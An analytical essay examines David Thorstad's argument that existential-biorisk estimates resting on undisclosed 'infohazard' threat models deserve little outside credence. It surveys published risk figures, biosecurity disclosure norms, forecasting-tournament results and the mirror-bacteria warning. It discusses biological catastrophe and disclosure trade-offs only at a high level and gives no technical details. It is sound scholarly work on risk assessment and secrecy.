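# Information hazards and public scrutiny: David Thorstad's objection to existential-risk estimates with undisclosed grounds

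## Biorisk estimates and the practice of withholding details

Existential biorisk is the chance that a natural or engineered disease kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, is a main funder of work on existential risk. Some of its leading figures think the chance of an existential biological catastrophe this century is above one per cent. Some of its biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, decline to share the details behind their worry because those details might help someone start an outbreak. The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in what is called the secrecy objection, that outsiders then have no reason to accept the numbers.

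### What the estimates measure

Global catastrophic biological risk is broader than existential biological risk. It is the chance of a worldwide biological disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. Writers draw the line in different places. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on the duties of states, follows the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in defining such an event as a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and companies cannot control. This definition doesn't specify what happens afterwards. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, have in mind severe damage to civilisation that could put its long-term survival in doubt. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a background in medicine, guesses that a biological event starts to threaten civilisation when it kills about a tenth of humanity. He gives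 this threshold in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a report for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism. Antimicrobial resistance falls short of it even in a worst case of 100 million deaths over 35 years.

Evidence that pandemics could kill many people may be poor evidence that they could cause an existential catastrophe. The great bubonic plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions they reached, and civilisation there faltered and then recovered. Someone can expect terrible pandemics this century and still doubt that any of them will drive humanity extinct. Existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

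The best-known figures come from *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He thinks the fossil record is strong evidence against a high risk of extinction from natural disease, and that most of the remaining natural risk is of permanent collapse. For engineered pandemics, the book discusses laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology to ever more people, a few of whom may want mass death. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, points out that these are personal estimates for the next hundred years, which Ord offers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) gives the range among leading effective altruists as 1.0 to 3.3% by 2100,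 the top of which matches Ord's 1 in 30.

Other attempts at a number, which Lewis collects in the 80,000 Hours report, mostly come out lower. They also concern extinction alone.

| Estimate | Cause | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 3.3% |
| Ord | Natural pandemics | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 0.01% |
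| 2008 survey (median) | Engineered pandemics | Extinction before 2100 | 2% |
| 2008 survey (median) | Natural pandemics | Extinction before 2100 | 0.05% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) | Release of laboratory pathogens | Extinction, per century | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) | Bioterrorism | Extinction, per century | 0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) | Biological warfare | Extinction, per century | 0.005% |

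The survey respondents also estimated the odds of smaller disasters. They thought a natural pandemic that killed a billion people was a hundred times as likely as one that caused human extinction (5% versus 0.05%). For engineered pandemics, the ratio was only five to one. But nobody had tested how well the respondents forecast, and the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the survey's estimates probably unreliable.

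Their own bioterrorism figure illustrates how many assumptions such a calculation requires. They assume that deaths from attacks follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but never negligible. The chance that a given attack kills at least five billion people is then five billion to the power of −0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. They guess that one in ten such disasters would lead to extinction, so with a hundred attacks in a century, the risk of extinction over that century is 0.014%. Lewis thinks the models may underestimate the risk, but he regards the extrapolation from small recorded attacks to billions of deaths as the main source of uncertainty, and he describes all the evidence for catastrophic biorisk as equivocal. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than two hundred times the bioterrorism estimate.

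Not everyone in the movement gives an estimate close to Ord's, either. In the comments under *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, one reader quotes 80,000 Hours as putting the risk of an existential biological catastrophe at around 0.1%.

### Information hazards

Biosecurity researchers use the term "information hazard", or "infohazard", when they decline to go into detail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2009) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, although they also do harm.

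Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that fission could power a bomb may be all a capable team needs, and news that someone has built one may spur others to try. An attention hazard can come from facts already in print, because a person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and experts who keep returning to a few of them shorten the search. The remaining forms are the example someone sets, what an act reveals about the person who performs it, and the vividness of a description. Bostrom also sorts hazards by the kind of damage they do. Most of the biosecurity cases are what he calls enemy hazards, in which an enemy grows stronger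 by learning something.

How much a researcher can safely disclose depends on the form of the hazard. If the danger lay only in data, a researcher could describe a threat in outline and leave out the technical details. With an idea hazard, the outline itself is dangerous, and with an attention hazard, even pointing to a published paper may be. Suppression is also risky, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden information is valuable. Bostrom does not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so calling something an "information hazard" does not by itself settle whether to publish it.

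Deciding what to publish is unusually awkward in biology because anything posted online reaches both sophisticated and unskilled adversaries. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out that the same fact can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in the hands of a lone terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or practical skill to use it. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, an easy discovery can circulate freely, because they probably have it already and defenders may gain from it. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing the same discovery gives many of them something they would never have found alone.

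The author also cannot take information back once it is published. Late attempts at secrecy tend to draw attention to the material, and a public dispute over whether a paper should have been published reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear. Information can also become more dangerous after release, as the techniques needed to exploit it get cheaper.

Lewis and colleagues discuss three cases, including research on mousepox and H5N1 bird flu. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, which raised the worry that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Critics thought the paper should not have been published. Its defenders replied that another laboratory might otherwise make the same mistake unknowingly, and some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Ten years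 later, two teams showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and a US advisory board recommended against publication. Supporters of the work said that people monitoring wild strains needed to know which mutations to look for, and the debate has continued since.

In the third case, by contrast, the researchers who discovered an apparently new botulinum toxin kept its genetic sequence out of public databases in 2013 because existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise it. This also limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

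When many people hold the same hazardous information and each decides alone whether to release it, the least cautious of them decides for everyone, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each holder misjudges the value of release by a random error. If release is actually harmful by one standard deviation of that error, a single holder releases the information about 16% of the time, but with four holders, the chance that at least one does is about one half.

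### The norm in effective altruist biosecurity

The movement taught both ideas to people who wanted to enter the field. In 2018, Claire Zabel was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In a conference talk, *Open Philanthropy Project update on biosecurity* (Zabel 2018), she showed the definitions on a slide and asked the audience to err on the side of caution. In an example from her own work, she wanted to show a document to someone she trusted and saw little risk in it, but she held it back because an adviser disagreed. If everyone released information whenever it felt right, she said, the community would "only be as safe as our least cautious person". She added that too much caution makes it hard to recruit people, and hard for them to know what to work on.

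The 2019 forum post *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes a community where non-experts learn to stay away from the topic of biorisk. Someone can end a conversation there by saying "Info hazard!" without giving reasons, because the reasons might be hazardous too. Lewis disagreed in the comments. He wrote that people are often, perhaps usually, discreet for a different reason, which is that biosecurity is a mature field with powerful stakeholders and great political sensitivity, where a clumsy outsider can discredit a good idea or the whole movement. One co-author replied that people had cut off discussions of disease even when the speaker was being careful.

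Two biosecurity specialists, Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian, set out more precise rules in a guide for reading groups and other beginners. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), in the version used by an introductory course on pandemics, tells participants not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, to draw on well-known history, and to consult others before doing anything as public as writing a blog post. It also lists topics that seem safe. People may discuss an imaginary respiratory virus with a 99% fatality rate and the contagiousness of measles, provided they don't speculate about the biology that would produce it. They may mention that some companies fail to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but should not list the companies. The safe topics also include the mousepox study and one of the two bird flu papers.

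The guide's cautions about casual discussion apply mainly to new and specific threat models, meaning accounts of who could cause a harm, by what means, and why defences would fail. Bakerlee and Alexanian think the downsides of discussing threat models will often outweigh the benefits. They generally discourage it even in small groups of trusted people, because trustworthiness is hard to vet. They allow for targeted disclosure, in which someone shares hazardous information only with the few people who can act on it, but they don't think a reading group is the place for it.

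Open Philanthropy may have helped set this norm. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* says that the funder "essentially" controlled access to all community-building in effective altruist biosecurity. According to the post, its staff were more cautious than other experts and had too little time for junior people to learn their reasoning, let alone criticise it. This is one person's account, though the author held an Open Philanthropy scholarship and had little to gain by complaining, and other facts are consistent with it. Zabel's talk also described a programme that paid for early careers in the field. Bakerlee worked at Open Philanthropy, and his guide refers people with doubts to him, to his colleague Snyder-Beattie, or to Alexanian, whom it describes as "not a grantmaker", so a beginner who asked whether something was safe to say might well be asking a future funder.

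Still, the funder did not produce a consensus. Alexanian wrote in the comments that some colleagues would think the guide encouraged secrecy too much, while more conservative ones might consider the guide itself an attention hazard. In *Anonymous answers*, 80,000 Hours' collection of views from unnamed biosecurity experts, one contributor wants threats discussed more openly, while another wants information handled sensitively for the sake of diplomacy. A grantmaker at another organisation, Effective Giving, said that much of the field's opacity came from lack of time, relations with donors and public relations rather than infohazards.

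### Thorstad's series on exaggerated risks

In a comment on the same post, an organiser of a local effective altruism group wrote that members, including biologists and engineers, tended to conclude that biology posed no existential threat. The organiser had no access to the threat models that might have changed their minds, and cited a blog post by Thorstad, which the organiser found disappointing, as an example of such thinking.

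Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. An interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical also introduces him as an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to effective altruism, so he knows the movement more closely than most of its critics do. His series "Exaggerating the risks", on his blog Reflective Altruism, argues that leading estimates of existential risk are too high. After an introduction, Parts 2 to 5 cover climate change, and Parts 6 to 8 cover a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. The posts on biorisk begin with Part 9, in July 2023.

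Thorstad explains that he had trouble getting effective altruists to tell him what the biorisk threat was supposed to be. With no threat model to examine, he began his posts on biorisk with reasons for skepticism. Parts 9 to 11 collect a dozen reasons why many experts in biosecurity and public health doubt that existential biorisk is high in the near term. In Part 12 he examines the estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and in Part 13, from December 2023, he searches Ord's chapter on pandemics for an argument strong enough to outweigh those doubts.

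## Thorstad's objection, step by step

In Part 9 of the series, from 8 July 2023, Thorstad describes asking high-ranking effective altruists, including some who worked in biosecurity, what the threat was. They told him that they could not give details because the details were an information hazard. He then proposed that they let a major public health agency, or even the CIA, assess the threat independently, but they refused. One of them said they understood why he could not believe them without a detailed argument for their views, and that they could "make do with that result".

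His suggestion amounts to a closed review, in which an independent party bound to confidentiality assesses the withheld evidence and reports a verdict.

Readers can't check this story, because Thorstad does not name the people or say how many he asked. He has also told it in slightly different ways. In a 2025 interview with Bio(un)ethical, he said he had asked one very senior effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA and had got no response, which is not the same as being refused a review. Thorstad is therefore relying on evidence that others can't check, which is what he objects to. This matters less in his case, because it isn't surprising that people in a field with strong norms against discussing threats declined to discuss them with a critic, and *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* contains similar complaints from inside the field.

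### The argument in premises

Thorstad does not set the objection out formally. Put into premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. A chance above 1% of existential biological catastrophe by 2100 is implausible on its face, so outsiders need strong evidence before they accept it.
2. The published arguments do not supply that evidence.
3. If better arguments exist, the people who have them will not share them.
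4. Nobody independent has examined those arguments and vouched for them.
5. Outsiders should not accept an implausible claim on the word of its proponents alone.
6. So outsiders have no good reason to accept the estimate.

The premise about taking people's word is the easiest to dispute. Patients believe doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, and a specialist's sincere opinion is some evidence even without reasons. The strength of that evidence depends on the specialist's record and on whether other specialists agree. Nobody has a record of predicting existential catastrophes, and whether other specialists agree is disputed.

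The same refusals could support three different conclusions: that outsiders need not accept the estimate, that the refusals are evidence against it, or that the specialists appeal to hazard in bad faith. Thorstad asserts only the first. He comes closest to the second in the Bio(un)ethical interview, where he brings up the refusals while criticising effective altruism's record of extreme predictions. Even there, he complains that he has looked for a detailed argument and can't get one.

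Thorstad doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, although his remark in Part 9 that the hazard is "apparently" too great even for the CIA is obviously sarcastic. The reply about making do with his disbelief is some evidence of sincerity, since someone who invented a hazard to be believed would not normally accept disbelief. But someone who already had funding and did not need his agreement might say the same thing.

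### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Whether a refusal counts against the estimate depends on who would refuse. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a strong hidden case exists, meaning one that would persuade a fair-minded expert that the risk is above 1%. Otherwise the hidden case is weak, or there isn't one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of a strong case after a refusal:

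P(strong | refusal) = 0.1 × P(refusal | strong) ÷ [0.1 × P(refusal | strong) + 0.9 × P(refusal | weak)]

The inputs below are invented, but they cover the main possibilities.

| Chance of refusal if the case is strong | Chance of refusal if the case is weak | Chance of a strong case after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Any value | The same value | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |

If specialists never discuss threat models with outsiders, an outsider learns nothing from a refusal, because the specialists would refuse whatever they knew. That assumption is fairly realistic in a field where the guide for beginners discourages such talk even among trusted friends. If people with a weak case often explain it because doing so is harmless, a refusal is mild evidence that the case is strong. But if people with a strong case tend to find a safe way to have it checked, while people with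 a weak one prefer not to, a refusal is evidence that the case is weak.

Thorstad made two requests, and refusing one is probably different evidence from refusing the other. Someone with a dangerous secret would very likely refuse to give the details to a philosopher who runs a blog. They would be less likely to refuse a closed review by a government agency, unless they distrusted the agency. An outsider could therefore put the probability of refusing to give details at 0.9 if there is a strong case and 0.6 if there isn't, and the probability of refusing review at 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The chance of a strong case then rises from 10% to 14% after the first refusal and falls to about 8% after the second, so with these numbers the two refusals together change the outsider's estimate only slightly.

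The outsider also has to turn this into an estimate of the risk. Suppose they would estimate the risk at 3% if a strong case exists and at 0.01% if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of a strong case, their overall estimate should be 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.3%. That is a tenth of the figure they were asked to accept, but thirty times the sceptical figure. If the chance were 6% or 14%, the estimate would be about 0.2% or 0.4%. So an outsider can reject the specialists' estimate, as Thorstad says, and still have to take the possibility of a hidden case seriously.

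Almost everything depends on the 10%. An outsider who began at 1% would end up with a risk of about 0.04%.

### Doubts first, then the published arguments

Most of Thorstad's work on biorisk is about that starting point, and several of his dozen reasons for doubt reappear in Part 13. He notes that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of a mammal driven extinct by disease, a rat on Christmas Island. Humans can also respond to an outbreak. Measures such as lockdowns may have cut cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province 67-fold by the end of February 2020. On engineered pathogens, he cites a study of synthetic biology by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect any real attack to use a second-rate strain and a crude method of delivery, and to kill far fewer people than in the usual scenarios.

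Thorstad thinks even Millett and Snyder-Beattie's low estimates have little credible support. He spends most of Part 13 on Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, going through Ord's chapter almost paragraph by paragraph. Ord surveys laboratory escapes and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic like the 1918 flu or worse. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks a pandemic like the 1918 flu has a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation for good. He adds that a thousand-page report on risky pathogen research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, does not mention existential risk. The report's worst modelled death toll is 80 million.

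He also thinks Ord is selective about the Soviet weapons programme. Ord reports its 9,000 scientists and huge stockpiles but leaves out how far it fell short. An expert Thorstad quotes believes it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a single battle. Thorstad also disputes Ord's account of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the 1990s, as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad's more important point is that Ord needs to show that biotechnology will soon give such people the means, not that they have the motive. At that point in the chapter, Ord asks two questions and gives no argument.

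Vasco Grilo posted Part 13 to the forum, where Steven Byrnes objected that the Soviet programme and today's amateur biology are poor guides to what people will be able to do in 2085. Evidence about the technology of 2085 does not exist yet, so its absence can't count for much. Grilo answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well, and that Ord's number still seemed ad hoc. Both points seem right to the extent that neither history nor Ord's chapter supports a precise figure for the end of the century.

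Byrnes also pointed out a weak argument about natural pandemics. Thorstad had written that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce a single existential catastrophe, but the relevant thought experiment is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which could be much deadlier.

Thorstad ends Part 13 with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When Bio(un)ethical's hosts asked him what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he just meant implausible, and that people weren't going to like the answer. He told them that all of his disagreement with effective altruists is about priors, the probabilities people assign before they look at the evidence. This limits his objection, because someone who starts with a much higher prior than his does not need extraordinary evidence, and can find Ord's chapter thin without lowering their estimate very much.

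Thorstad has firmer views about where the evidence should appear. In an October 2025 podcast interview, he told Jacob Haimes that he wants serious papers that have been through expert review at good journals, and that people kept asking him to respond to forum posts, chats and blogs instead. A strong hidden case could never meet this standard, because its holders think publishing it in a journal would be dangerous. Closed review is therefore the only test he has proposed that a truly dangerous argument could pass, which makes his offer of it very important to his position.

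Thorstad's own case on biorisk does not meet the standard either. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) lists five academic papers he has written about longtermism, the view that the far future should be a major moral priority. None of the papers is about biorisk. He adds that much of his academic work is significantly better than his blogging.

### The dispute over expert opinion

Thorstad's low starting point also depends on his claim, in Part 13, that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. A commenter called ClimateDoc checked Part 10 for the evidence and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened.

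Thorstad replied that he considered the claim uncontroversial, and asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to say so publicly. Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on a biological advisory board in an EU member state. Laas had already written that he could not see the risk coming close to 1% unless research on countermeasures spread dangerous agents to more laboratories.

JWS, a commenter who generally likes Thorstad's work, said that it was up to Thorstad to provide the evidence. JWS thought Thorstad might well be right about the experts but was showing the overconfidence he often criticises in effective altruists. JWS had also noticed that Part 11 cites a forecasting tournament selectively. Thorstad reports that skilled generalist forecasters cut their estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens from 0.1% to 0.01% during the tournament, but leaves out that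 the experts raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%.

The criticism is fair, because the views of about a dozen people, some of whom worked together, cannot show what most of a large field believes. Laas adds only one more sceptic with relevant experience. The effective altruists in the exchange did not have a representative survey either.

### The forecasting tournament

The tournament that JWS mentioned is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts, including 14 on biorisk, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and then debated in teams.

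Bridget Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers excluded the questions about extinction from pathogens from this process because they were concerned that discussion and written reasons might generate information hazards. Participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, and gave numbers without reasons. The organisers were not responding to a critic, so this is a small piece of evidence that people in this field appeal to information hazards sincerely.

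| Outcome, engineered pathogens | Debated in the tournament? | Biorisk experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people die within five years | Yes | 10.25% | 4% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | No | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 | No | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts' 1% is a third of Ord's figure, though Ord's also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. The 1% estimate is hard to reconcile with deep scepticism among experts, but it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Only seven of the original 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly from groups that work on existential risk. Grilo pointed out in a comment on Thorstad's post that about 42% of the tournament's experts, across all subjects, had attended an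 effective altruism meetup.

The experts' extinction forecast also fits badly with their other answers. Their median forecast for the number of times a biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. The superforecasters' medians were slightly higher, at 0.15 and 0.038. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to specific routes, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions missed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Undisclosed threat models could also explain the mismatch. But the experts could have raised their bioweapon forecasts without revealing why, so any such threat would have to arise mostly after 2050 or fall outside the questions.

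The gap between the experts and the superforecasters seems to grow with the severity of the outcome, whether or not people could discuss it. Nobody debated the question about extinction or the one about a tenth of humanity dying, yet the gap was a hundredfold on the first, while on the second the experts' estimate was less than four times the superforecasters'. The gap was also much smaller on the question that people could debate than on extinction, but this doesn't show that secrecy caused the difference.

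The results on AI are also evidence against blaming secrecy for the disagreement, because participants could argue openly about extinction from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, neither side materially changed the other's views. The disagreement led to a follow-up project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In spring 2023, 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it worked together to find out why they disagreed.

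So a large gap can remain after months of open argument, and full disclosure on biorisk might not close the gap between experts and superforecasters. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a biological threat model may include claims that a laboratory scientist could check, whereas much of the argument about AI in 2022 concerned systems that nobody had built.

It is also unclear which group an outsider should trust. Superforecasters earned their name on short-range questions, and on AI they have since done worse than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by then. For three tests of language models, the experts had put the probability of AI reaching the scores it did at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.3%,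 7.2% and 20.1%.

Thorstad told Bio(un)ethical that accuracy over a year or two is no reason to trust anyone's forecast of human extinction. If he is right, outsiders should discount the experts' estimate of 1%. But then he can't use the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% to support his doubts, as he did in Part 11.

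## How biosecurity researchers defend withholding, and what they have since published

Most defenders of withholding were not answering Thorstad. Gregory Lewis made his case in a forum comment that predates Thorstad's posts on biorisk, and Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guide for beginners. The closest to a direct reply is Alexanian's 2023 comment answering the local group organiser who had cited Thorstad's post.

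### Telling only the people who can act

Lewis was replying to a writer who thought that technical details should stay secret but that broad ideas about risk were generally safe to discuss. He doubts that the distinction is that clear. A broad idea can create most of the danger, as with Bostrom's idea hazards, because recognizing that a piece of biology has a harmful use may be harder than any later step.

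Lewis recommends targeted disclosure. The people who can reduce a given biological risk are usually few and well known, so telling them gets most of the benefit, while telling everyone else mostly adds danger. Crawford and colleagues, who also discuss the harms of secrecy, agree that for some ideas a conversation with one key researcher is nearly as good as publication. Computer security has a similar norm, under which whoever finds a flaw tells the party that can fix it before telling anyone else. Lewis expects fixes in biology to be much harder than a software update, which makes early publication worse.

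He also considers people who need to compare biorisk with other causes. He thinks less hazardous information is enough for most of them, perhaps with some guidance from the prevailing views of the movement's "cognoscenti". The exceptions are a few people who allocate large amounts of money or labour between causes, and they could receive private briefings.

This won't satisfy Thorstad, since he disputes the judgement of insiders. He also had not asked for publication, and a confidential review by a health agency or the CIA would be a form of targeted disclosure. Lewis's reasoning therefore supports withholding details from a blogger much more than it supports refusing such a review. Lewis could reply that each additional person who knows a secret might leak it, and that an agency asked only to grade an estimate has no use for the details. But if the threat is real, health agencies and intelligence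 services are among the bodies most able to act on it.

### What an early disclosure would cost

Bakerlee and Alexanian offer some historical evidence that talking about biological weapons can be dangerous. In a 1999 email, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group became aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. Bakerlee and Alexanian also try to quantify the harm.

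Suppose a new weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biorisk over the next 30 years, and that other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years. The world would face the threat for 20 years if everyone who knows of the design kept quiet, and for 30 years, or 50% longer, if someone published it today. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to time, Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the 30-year risk of a global biological catastrophe.

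The last step is a mistake. The 5% was a share of the total risk, so half of it is 2.5% of the total risk, not 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk is R when everyone keeps quiet, the design contributes 0.05R. Publication raises this to 0.075R, and the total to 1.025R. To add 2.5 percentage points, the design would need a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself.

The table gives the corrected cost for three values of R. The first two are the forecasting tournament's median estimates, from experts and superforecasters respectively, of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity. Those estimates cover the period to 2100, so they are probably too high for 30 years. The third value reflects a much more sceptical view.

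| Total risk, R | Added by publication (percentage points) | Expected extra deaths, if a catastrophe kills 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.075 | 600,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.02 | 160,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.00025 | 2,000 |

Even 2,000 expected deaths is a good reason not to post a weapon design to win an argument, so the correction doesn't refute the case for caution. But it makes the expected harm from disclosure depend on R, which is close to what the two sides are arguing about. A sceptic will expect disclosure to do fairly little harm, while someone who already believes the risk is high will think secrecy essential and so miss criticism that might have shown the estimate to be wrong.

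The example also leaves out any benefit from publication, which would grow with R too if defenders could use the information. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect little benefit, because weaknesses in biological systems are often much harder to patch than weaknesses in software, and because the best response to many threats is something people should do anyway, such as improving indoor air or building vaccine platforms that can adapt quickly. They say they worked out their own priorities mostly from past weapons programmes and from gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. They would bet that a decision about priorities rarely depends on the details of a speculative threat. They agree with the objection that this caution is awful for the field's ability to find out what is true.

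But if the historical record is enough to set priorities, as they and Lewis suggest, then the hidden details add little to the case for biorisk, and outsiders can judge that case on public evidence, as Thorstad tried to do. If the hidden details do matter a great deal, then less hazardous information is not enough to assess the estimate. A defender could say that history shows biorisk deserves serious work, while only the details would justify a figure above 1%. That seems to me the most reasonable position for a defender, but a defender who takes it can no longer expect outsiders to accept the figure.

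### Policy without the existential claim

In her reply to the organiser, Alexanian grants that it is fairly hard to show that biology poses an existential risk and not just a catastrophic one. She thinks this matters less than people in the movement assume, because hardly anyone outside it would treat "not an existential risk" as "not very important". She suspects that a threat model detailed enough to convince someone who ranks causes by existential risk would often be too hazardous to be worth producing.

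Another commenter under *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* advises advocates to use the least hazardous justification they can find for each policy. Natural pandemics justify most measures for responding to an outbreak, and laboratory accidents justify many measures for preventing one. Very few policies need an argument about engineered weapons.

This is sensible policy advice, but Thorstad disputes the existential risk figure, not the value of preparing for pandemics. The figure also affects how much to spend. Nadia Montazeri, who wrote the post, gives the example of buying powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people. At $500 each, they would cost $40 billion before storage and last about five years. She thinks advocates need strong arguments about irretrievable destruction to justify such a sum, and that those arguments require a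 detailed understanding of the threats.

Montazeri also describes how deference to senior people affects the field. One researcher told her that beginners fixate on a small "gospel" of approved projects. One of her mentors said that advisers who can't explain their recommendations make other people suspicious, and that this was already causing a backlash against effective altruism in biosecurity.

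Thorstad quoted the remark about a backlash in his series, and a reader who traced it to Montazeri's post found no examples there. Alexanian supplied a few, including a 2019 article by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos and Thorstad's own series, but she described them as suspicion or criticism. The reader pointed out that Lentzos seemed to be objecting to the attention paid to very unlikely disasters rather than to secrecy. The thread therefore contains little evidence that withholding details has caused a backlash.

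Better evidence of discontent inside the field comes from 80,000 Hours, which published answers on infohazards from 11 mid-career or senior specialists, some of them outside effective altruism. It chose people it considered trustworthy, so they are not a representative sample. Expert 11 would disclose threats publicly only when absolutely necessary, and notes that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Expert 5 thinks a realistic account of how expensive and difficult a biological weapon is would discourage attackers, whereas exciting stories about a billion deaths inspire them. Expert 9 favours publicity because many weaknesses need governments to fix them. Expert 3 had the same difficulty as Thorstad despite working in the field. When they started in biosecurity, they struggled to find out what the problem was because people wouldn't spell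 it out.

Expert 7 has heard some of the secrets and is "generally pretty unimpressed" by them. Expert 7 says that a few people have used concerns about infohazards to gain a great deal of power, and that they make too many mistakes in the areas Expert 7 can assess to deserve so much trust. Expert 7 suspects severe errors in their threat models but doesn't have enough information to identify them. This supports Thorstad's premise that nobody independent has checked the hidden arguments, but it doesn't show that the specialists overestimate the risk, since the errors could also lead them to underestimate it.

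### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out a detailed threat model for mirror bacteria in *Science*. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The paper argues that immune systems and natural predators might fail to deal with such an organism, which could then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody can make one yet, and the authors think the capability is at least a decade away and recommend that nobody try. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, the paper has 38 authors in nine countries and comes with a 300-page technical report.

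Adamala and colleagues cite earlier discussions of the danger but say that no one had analysed it thoroughly, and a forum commenter noticed that the economist Robin Hanson had raised it 14 years before. Most of the authors were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two of them describe giving up their enthusiasm for the project. Thorstad relies on the doubts of experts who may not have seen the hidden threat models. This case is a problem for him because relevant experts had similar doubts and lost them after a detailed analysis.

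The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* explains that the group went public because well-meaning scientists, with support from several funders, were already working towards mirror life and could cause irreversible harm by accident. Nobody could steer them away without making the danger widely known. The group also thought that disclosure would give malicious people very little to act on soon, because creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. Scientists could keep it that difficult by agreeing not to develop certain components, but they had to start before it became easier.

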